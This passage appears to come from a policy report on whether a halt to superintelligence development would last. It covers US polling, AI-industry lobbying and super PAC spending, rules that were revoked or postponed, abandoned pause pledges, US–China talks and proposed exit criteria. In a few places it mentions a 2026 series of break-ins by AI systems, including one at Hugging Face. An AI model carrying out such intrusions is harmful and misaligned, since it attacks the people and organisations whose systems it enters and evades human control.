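The AI Policy Institute put its three questions to the same people in one sitting, and support for something like a halt ranged from 21% to 82%. The 82% figure was high because the statement sounds reasonable and came with no argument against it. The 21% chose a ban that, as worded in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), was close to an open-ended halt. It would make more powerful systems illegal "for the time being", until research proved them safe. The other option required safety measures that would prevent AI "from evading human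 control". Anyone who believed those measures would work had little reason to choose a ban. Advocates of a halt think nobody can yet provide such measures, and the question did not test what voters would prefer if they shared that view.

A company that wanted a halt lifted could erode public support for it over time by offering strict safety rules instead, without having to persuade voters that superintelligence was harmless. On these figures, two-thirds of voters might accept that offer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly summarizes its own September 2026 poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

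Some of the public would go further than most advocates. In the 2025 survey, 30% thought nobody should ever build superhuman AI. If those people held to that view, the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence requires would be much harder to reach.

### Costs, China and time

People can tell a pollster they support a halt without giving anything up, and few polls have mentioned a halt's downsides. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. In Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), 79% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57% wanted more government oversight even if it meant slower progress. Demand Progress campaigns for such rules, and the two questions differ in other ways, so the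 mention of slower progress may not explain the whole gap. Support might fall further if the question replaced "slower progress" with a specific loss, such as a ten-year delay to a cancer treatment or a smaller pension because technology shares had collapsed.

Mentioning China makes less difference than one might expect, at least when the alternative is careful development. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the AP-NORC poll, where about eight in ten adults rated human control of AI as extremely or very important for the government, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

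International agreements are less popular. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards, and warned that China might carry on without restrictions, 55% were in favour and 26% against. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act alone. Democrats and Republicans differed sharply. A halt would need this kind of coordination, and a split between the parties would leave it vulnerable to changes of government.

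None of these polls specifies how many years a halt would last. Someone who imagines a two-year pause and someone who imagines a thirty-year one can both support a pause "until safety is proven", and a pollster would count them as agreeing.

### How much voters care

Most voters who expect AI to cause a catastrophe still care more about other issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all those polled put AI among their top two issues. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters in the November midterms named the economy as the most important issue, and three in ten named the state of democracy.

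At today's level of interest, a politician would therefore lose few votes by quietly loosening a halt or by keeping it too long. That would leave the decision largely to people with stronger feelings or more money at stake, including companies that already spend heavily on campaigns. But interest can rise quickly. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, and The Argument's analysts compare it to abortion, where polls underestimated the reaction until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

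### Is support growing?

Nobody seems to have asked the public the same question about a halt every year, as Gallup has about cloning. The record is also very short, since the Future of Life Institute believed its 2025 survey, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, was the first large survey of the public on developing superhuman AI.

Older polls give only a rough starting point. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), an advocacy group's list of polls, includes a 2023 poll in which 72% preferred to slow AI down and a March 2026 poll in which 66% did. The questions were different, so these figures don't show a decline. They do suggest that a large majority has favored slowing AI down for about three years, during which AI companies sped up.

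Opinion has mostly worsened on other AI questions that pollsters have repeated. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. Quinnipiac University (2026), which ran that poll, found that the share who say the government does too little to regulate AI had risen from 69% to 74%. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. However, Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, which was more than in 2023 and 2024, though down from 31% in 2025.

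A better way to study patience is to question the same people repeatedly. The survey behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) does this, and re-interviewed 93% of its respondents within a few months. If a halt began, researchers could use a panel like this to see whether supporters were changing their minds.

There is much less polling outside the United States, and Finke describes the data from most countries as sparse. In Britain, about 60% of adults favoured banning AI smarter than humans in a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI. There appears to be no public poll in China on a halt or a ban on superintelligence. This is a serious gap, because China would have to be a founder of any halt. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI products, compared with 39% of Americans. This is weak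 evidence about support for a halt, because someone can like today's products and still fear superintelligence. Chinese respondents might also hesitate to contradict official policy, and their government doesn't have to win elections.

### What COVID-19 showed about patience

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments asked almost everyone to accept restrictions for an unknown length of time. Petherick and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, used repeated surveys of about 240,000 people in 14 countries from March to December 2020. People gradually became less careful about keeping their distance, but the decline was fairly small, slowed over time, and partly reversed late in the year. Mask-wearing, which takes little effort and soon becomes a habit, increased over the same months, whereas staying away from friends gets harder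 with time.

Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt (2022) followed about 50,000 British adults from April 2020 to February 2021. Most reported complying about as well in the second wave of infections as in the first, and about 15% reported complying noticeably less. Although people may exaggerate how well they follow rules, and neither study lasted a year, the public was more patient than many officials had feared.

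Lockdowns took away things people already had, such as school, work and seeing their families. A halt would let most people keep using existing AI and would mainly deprive them of future benefits, such as new medicines. People seldom protest about going without something that hasn't been invented, so public support for a halt might well outlast support for lockdowns.

Support for a halt might also fade because, if the halt succeeded, there would be no news of deaths to remind people why it existed. In 2020, such news kept reminding people why the pandemic restrictions were in place. And if governments ever had to extend the limits to ordinary computers, people would be losing something they already owned.

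### Who loses most by waiting

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and a safe superintelligence would raise that to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

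A third choice is to wait until the operation is safer, and how long a patient should wait depends on how ill they are. Suppose everyone has an 80% chance of surviving a launch today and would have an 82% chance after another year of safety research. A 40-year-old American has about a 0.2% chance of dying during that year, so waiting raises their chance of reaching the new era from 80% to nearly 82%. An 85-year-old has about a 9% chance of dying first, so waiting lowers that chance to about 75%. Someone with a terminal illness would lose even more by waiting.

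Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off also favours an earlier launch. Poor people tend to die younger and would have the most to gain from abundance, if they received a share of it. The argument depends on superintelligence delivering very long lives, and it counts only people alive today. But old, sick and poor people have the strongest selfish reasons to oppose a long halt if the argument is even partly right.

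So far, though, old and poor people seem more wary of AI than young and rich people. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In the 2025 survey by Bryson Gillette, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach among households earning less than $50,000, but did not make the top three among richer ones. Older people's concern doesn't seem to come from ignorance of AI's possible benefits. CBS News (2026) found in a May poll that 79% of people over 65 thought AI companies were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances, compared with 65% of people under 30. Older people may not believe cures would arrive in time to help them, or they may care more about their grandchildren than about living longer themselves.

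The polls don't separate out seriously ill people, who are the most likely of the three groups to organise. In the late 1980s, dying AIDS activists successfully pressed American regulators to give patients faster access to experimental drugs, which they could name. Under a halt, patients would at first have no specific treatment to demand, because they would be hoping for a cure from an AI nobody had built. People also seem to think less powerful AI could do much to cure disease. In the 2025 survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to build AI as capable as human experts, while 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI.

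A patients' lobby would become much more likely if respected scientists began to say that superintelligence was nearly safe. It could then help keep the halt from hardening, because few other voters would have such an urgent reason to demand an end to it. Companies could also fund such a lobby much earlier, and legislators would find it hard to argue with dying people even if they knew companies were funding the campaign.

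The age gap could slowly weaken support for a halt. After 20 years, many of today's most worried voters would be dead, and support would fall if people now under 35 kept their present views into middle age. But people may grow more cautious as they get older, and young adults are already souring on AI. Gallup found that the recent drop in trust was especially large among them.

### Anger about the AI people already have

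Support for a halt could stay high for years, because the AI systems that worry people would remain in use. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of workers were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, and that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance.

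Direct experience of AI may also make people more willing to support bans. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two with the most exposure to AI. If existing models kept replacing workers in one industry after another, or caused more incidents like the break-ins of 2026, voters might easily remember why they had wanted a halt.

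But a halt on superintelligence would not give anyone their job back. The public might reasonably decide that the halt had failed and demand limits on the AI employers were already using. Those limits would be stricter than the halt and would threaten many more businesses. Or people might settle for retraining and a guaranteed income, and lose interest in what the laboratories did next.

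## Observed politics: lobbying, investment and policy reversals in AI since 2023

The companies and investors hurt by a halt would fight it, so voters alone would not decide whether it lasted. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have adopted several restraints on AI that are much weaker than a halt, and have already revoked, postponed or rewritten some of them.

If companies can get rid of a reporting rule, that suggests, though only weakly, that they could get rid of a ban. A halt would cost them far more than any rule so far, so they would fight it harder. On the other hand, governments adopted the existing rules without really believing that AI might kill everyone, and they would probably agree to a halt only if they did believe it.

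### What the losers stand to lose

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $20 billion each and would be worth $600 to each of 330 million Americans. The public would gain about twice what the companies lost. But a company would profit from spending $100 million on lobbying if that raised its chance of blocking the rule by more than half a percentage point. A citizen who spent a weekend writing to legislators would hardly change the odds, and would get the $600 anyway if other people got the rule passed. A halt fits this pattern well because its main benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe for everyone, including people not yet born, who can't lobby.

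The losers from a halt would have a great deal at stake. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Fortune's October figures put the first four companies' capital spending in 2026 at as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. China has less to lose, but still a lot. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that AI investment there would reach $98 billion in 2025.

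Investors also expect enormous profits from companies that build the models. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and the Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. By 4 December, according to Fortune, its shares had risen to about 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of around $2.2 trillion. Pension funds and small savers can now own these shares, so a halt would also hurt many people who have never thought of themselves as AI investors.

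A halt wouldn't destroy all of this value. If people could keep using existing models, as MIRI's draft agreement allows, the data centres would still have customers. But investors are paying for growth, and much of that growth depends on better models.

Direct lobbying is rising quickly from a low base. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together spent slightly less than that in the first half of the year, based on figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial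 Times reporting.

These lobbying totals don't measure opposition to regulation. They combine spending on the control of advanced AI with spending on chip exports, government contracts and child safety, and some companies want more rules. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic outspent Nvidia in the second quarter. Part of Anthropic's spending probably paid for arguments in favour of tighter regulation.

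### Super PACs on both sides

The 2026 US midterm elections were a more direct test of what AI money can do against public opinion. Much of the money went through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million of spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats. That is a record for the industry, but the four largest builders of data centres, which spend $740 billion a year, spend more than that every hour. They could afford a far larger campaign if they thought a halt was likely.

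Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

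*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses a different tracker with a slightly lower total, finds that groups favouring tougher rules spent $44.4 million while the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Olson's theory suggests the opposite, that opponents of regulation should have outspent its supporters. The theory can still partly explain the result, because Anthropic is a concentrated interest too and may expect to do well under strict rules. But Public First campaigned for safeguards, not a halt, so the election doesn't show how much anyone would spend to keep a halt in place.

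| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Alex Bores, about $15 million from Public First for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | About $4.8 million from pro-industry groups for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | About $860,000 from Public First for Scott Singer, about $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz | Moskowitz won |
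| Montana 1st District | About $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| Colorado 8th District | About $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026). White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* gives a lower total for South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, mocked Graham over the money, calling her "Data Center Darline".

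Leading the Future could claim Bores's defeat in New York as a win. He had co-written the state's RAISE Act, one of the first American laws on the most powerful AI models, and the network wanted to deter other legislators from backing such laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The network's money may have helped defeat Bores, but it didn't elect an opponent of regulation, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Nobody has measured whether the spending deterred legislators elsewhere.

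The industry became more cautious afterwards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

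Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and all eleven candidates whom two smaller pro-regulation groups opposed lost. These results do not necessarily show that voters now punish anyone who takes AI money, because win rates can mislead. For example, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC announced that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

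The eleven defeats deserve the same suspicion. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Democrats won control of Congress, so many of those Republicans might have lost anyway. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people said the same of other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

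The industry also spent much of its money on races that drew little public attention. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, where it could not change the result but could win favor with someone certain to be in Congress. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on issues the public ignores and does much worse on issues the public follows closely. If he is right, a halt would be fairly safe from lobbyists while voters were angry about AI, but much less safe ten years later, when the details were being handled by committees that get little press coverage.

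### Government rules that fell or slipped

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first broad American attempt to oversee the most powerful models. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's proposed cap, had to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office. An executive order takes only a signature to undo, and new governments rarely leave treaties so quickly.

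Industry money does not explain this reversal well. Republicans had already promised it in their July 2024 platform, and Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, dates the AI industry's heavy political spending from late 2024. Some future donors did want the order gone. Andreessen and Horowitz gave Biden's AI policy as one of their reasons for endorsing Trump, but they endorsed him later that July, after the platform came out.

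Campaign Legal Center says the industry's spending on the incoming Trump administration produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. That may be true, but a president who already favours light regulation will attract money from companies that want it. Showing that a donation changed a policy would require evidence that the president would otherwise have acted differently.

The European Union postponed part of its AI Act before it applied, a reversal that didn't depend on a new president. The Act sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that July, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into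 Force*.

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute Europe's wider retreat from AI safety to industry pressure, fear of American retaliation and worry about economic growth. The European Commission said the delay was because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. All of these probably mattered, but the public record doesn't show how much each one did. The same amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, so the EU tightened the rules on a harm with obvious victims while relaxing those on more abstract risks.

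The evidence of influence is better for an earlier stage of the same law, where a company's written requests can be compared with the text that followed. In 2023 Time magazine published a paper in which OpenAI had argued to EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. Several changes that OpenAI had asked for appeared in the text the European Parliament approved that June. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI may not have been decisive.

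American policy changed again in June 2026, after the end of Biden's order. A new executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July, 19 days later. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events as the start of a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

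This intervention applied to the release of models, not their development. Anthropic lost less than three weeks of sales from the two models and could keep training their successors, so the case provides little evidence of how a company would respond if a government stopped its research. It does show that the US government can act against one of the world's most valuable companies within days and without a new law. The government changed course again almost as quickly, and a halt that depended on similar official discretion could end just as suddenly.

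### What became of the promises to pause

Some AI companies promised to stop on their own if development became too dangerous. Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it committed not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures for them. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta made a similar commitment not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself.

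In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped the central promise of its safety policy in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

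A sceptic can fairly say that Anthropic's promise lasted only until keeping it was about to hurt the company. Anthropic can fairly reply that it can't make the world safer by falling from second place to fifth. This resembles the stag hunt described earlier, in which each party would hold back if it were sure the others would. A binding halt is meant to remove that excuse by stopping everyone at once. The broken promises are therefore strong evidence against relying on one company's voluntary restraint, but only weak evidence against a halt that governments could enforce.

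AI companies sometimes pause work when something frightens them. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an online dialogue about whether a pause would backfire, mentions that OpenAI paused training of the models involved in a 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But OpenAI chose this pause itself, applied it only to particular models, and could end it whenever it liked.

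### State laws that survived

American states have kept their AI laws despite considerable federal pressure. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. That December, Trump signed an executive order aimed at overturning state laws, and the super PAC Leading the Future was already raising money for the same cause. A year later, the three most important state laws on frontier models are all still law.

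California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and cuts the reporting time to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for an American state. The rules have become stricter as they spread, while the industry was building up its political funds.

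All three laws are cheap to obey, though, and none stops a company from training a model. California's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after several large companies opposed it. The reason he gave was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. New York's legislature set the maximum fine for a first violation at $10 million, then lowered it to $1 million in negotiations with the governor. Some of this looks like successful lobbying, but governors with doubts about the bills might have done the same without it.

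A transparency law would still be of some use in enforcing a halt. Inspectors would need to know who is training what, and a developer that already files reports and lets auditors in would find it harder to hide a large project.

### Support from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, so their request seems to conflict with the theory that people always lobby for their own wealth. But they asked for the ability to slow down rather than a slowdown, so signing did not yet cost them any money.

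Company leaders soon went further. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training runs, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

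David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The charge has some merit, because a company worth $2 trillion can meet testing requirements more easily than a new one can, and a slower race suits whoever is ahead. But someone who sincerely feared AI would make the same proposal, and Amodei has warned about these dangers for years. Supporting a measure that would end Anthropic's lead would be stronger evidence that he is sincere. An open-ended halt would take away both the lead and the reward for winning the race, and Amodei opposes one.

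On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that their leaders' public statements in favour of slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press. The US Chamber of Commerce later questioned antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

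Whatever the courts decide, the suit is a bigger obstacle to a voluntary slowdown than to a halt imposed by law. Antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from privately agreeing to produce less. But American law generally lets them ask the government for a rule together, and obeying that rule requires no agreement between them. The suit may even push worried companies to ask for legislation, since that is the legally safer way to slow down.

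### Trump and Xi

President Trump's position on AI swung back and forth during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

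The first half of this sequence could encourage people who hope for a halt, while the second could support the view that a halt would collapse. If a president's stated view can change this much in ten weeks, an agreement with no end date would need more than that president's personal support to last.

Talks between the US and China have achieved more than many people expected, though still much less than a halt would need. In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues judged that binding coordination on AI was close to impossible, partly because China could not accept outside access to confidential models and training methods. By September the two countries had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to have a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said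 in its account of the meeting that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said humans would always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

These statements don't limit development, and neither side has offered to let the other inspect anything. They are still useful evidence of willingness to talk. Wilkinson and colleagues had predicted that a crisis might make cooperation possible where foresight had failed, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety. The talks followed a summer of break-ins by AI systems, which fits their theory but doesn't prove it, since trade and other disputes also gave the two leaders reasons to meet. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that rules written after a crisis can be badly designed and prone to failure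 if nobody has prepared for them.

### After a halt began

All of this happened while AI companies were growing fast, and a halt would change who had money and what they wanted. Share prices would probably fall first. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, and Reuters listed among the causes a worry that the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. An agreement to stop developing better models would be a much greater shock. Governments would face the fiercest opposition then, perhaps during a recession that voters blamed on the halt.

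Some of the pressure would then ease. Investors can only write down an asset once, and people who bought the shares afterwards at a low price would have lost nothing. Laboratories with no new models to sell would cut staff, including lobbyists. Companies write off AI chips over about five or six years, so the owners' wish to use them for large training runs would be strongest early on. Leases last longer, so a company with 25 years of rent left to pay on an empty data centre would have a lasting reason to support resumption.

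Shareholders would have less cash to spend on politics during the halt, but their motive would be as strong as ever because they would still have a lot to gain from ending it. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion fell to $500 billion when the halt began and would recover fully if it ended. Raising the chance of the halt ending by one percentage point would be worth $15 billion to its owners.

Once a halt was in force, its opponents would have to change the law instead of merely blocking a new one. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 policy disputes in Washington and found that money made surprisingly little difference to who won, largely because the most common outcome was that nothing changed. This inertia now protects AI companies from a halt, but it would protect a halt once one was in force, even if the halt was no longer needed.

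Some companies might even come to like a halt. If nobody could train a better model, the owner of the best existing one could charge more for it without fear of being overtaken. Inspectors, monitored data centres and firms that sell verification equipment would depend on the halt for their income. They too would be concentrated interests, and they would lobby to entrench the halt.

In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, predicts both kinds of failure. Antra thinks that even the threat of real regulation would scatter research into grey and black markets, and that restrictions on training could not last more than three or four years without defection. But antra also thinks politics would make it virtually impossible to lift a pause. Both predictions could come true at once, much as happened with whaling. They are one person's opinions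 from an informal chat, with no calculation behind them, though the limit of three or four years is close to Carlsmith's more careful estimate of a few years.

Ordinary users would probably be a weak lobby for resumption at first, because they would keep the AI they already had, but defence ministries would be a strong one. They don't depend on investors, so a fall in share prices wouldn't reduce their interest in better weapons and intelligence. The Pentagon has already resisted limits on AI. When Anthropic asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026. Generals might accept a halt if they were confident that China was keeping to it. If they lost that confidence, they could press for resumption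 in classified briefings, where voters and rival lobbyists wouldn't hear the argument.

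## Proposed exit criteria and whether they would make a halt last longer

Lobbyists and generals would find it easier to argue for ending a halt if nobody had agreed on the conditions for lifting it. Exit criteria might keep governments patient, and might also prevent a halt from continuing after it had served its purpose. No government has tried them on AI, so the evidence comes from other treaties and from reasoning about incentives.

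Few people have studied the question closely. The main exception is Finke, in the July 2026 paper cited earlier on notice periods. Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, while some weaker states have stayed out. The members can't switch off one another's chips, so a great power that broke the agreement would risk little more than its reputation.

### What earlier treaties say about ending

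Finke compared eight agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None includes conditions for ending it once its goal has been met. They mostly set out how long the agreement lasts and how an unhappy member can leave.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because most of these treaties have permanent goals. Nobody expects biological weapons to become safe to own, for example. Most advocates of an AI halt do expect it to end, so they can't assume the usual treaty language will be enough.

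The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a useful precedent for a fixed term. It limited the tonnage and gun size of warships that nobody had built yet, much as a compute cap limits future models. It was to last until at least the end of 1936, and any member could end it for everyone on or after that date by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the first possible date. By then, according to Finke, several members had broken its spirit or its terms. A new naval arms race followed.

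### Four tests and seven kinds of condition

Finke judges possible conditions by four tests. An accurate condition is met only when the risks have really been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy it artificially or somebody tries to block it. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. A condition preserves sovereignty if a government that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out. A condition has precedent if something similar has worked before. Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict, because progress in safety is hard to measure in a way everybody accepts.

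| Condition for loosening or ending the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
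| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. Having no exit condition scores high on verifiability because there is nothing to verify, but that wouldn't help two governments that disagreed about whether the danger had passed. Finke also rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table.

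An absence of incidents seems a poor test for ending the halt. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A few years without incidents would reveal little about models that nobody had been allowed to build, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents on purpose. If the halt could end only once a global AI project was in place, any country the project needed could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

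Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition Finke rates as highly accurate. But somebody would have to turn it into a test. A council of experts could estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might reject its estimate, for example because they worried more than the council about unemployment or were less cautious about extinction.

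The council could instead judge narrower achievements, similar to the prize problems that mathematicians set. Researchers might have to build a capable AI with mathematical proofs of its safety, one whose outputs they could explain through a complete list of the concepts it uses internally, or one that skilled attackers couldn't trick into giving harmful answers. Finke doesn't recommend any particular one and thinks none would be enough alone.

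Finke considers accuracy the most important test, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order is based on the assumption that governments expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The order affects which exit criterion comes first. If each rating is worth one to three points and the four tests are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1, preparedness comes first with 23 points out of 30, and a fixed time limit gets 19. With equal weights, the time limit comes first with 9 points out of 12, and preparedness gets 8. A government that takes the danger less seriously will probably prefer the time limit because it is simpler.

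### Five years and then a decision

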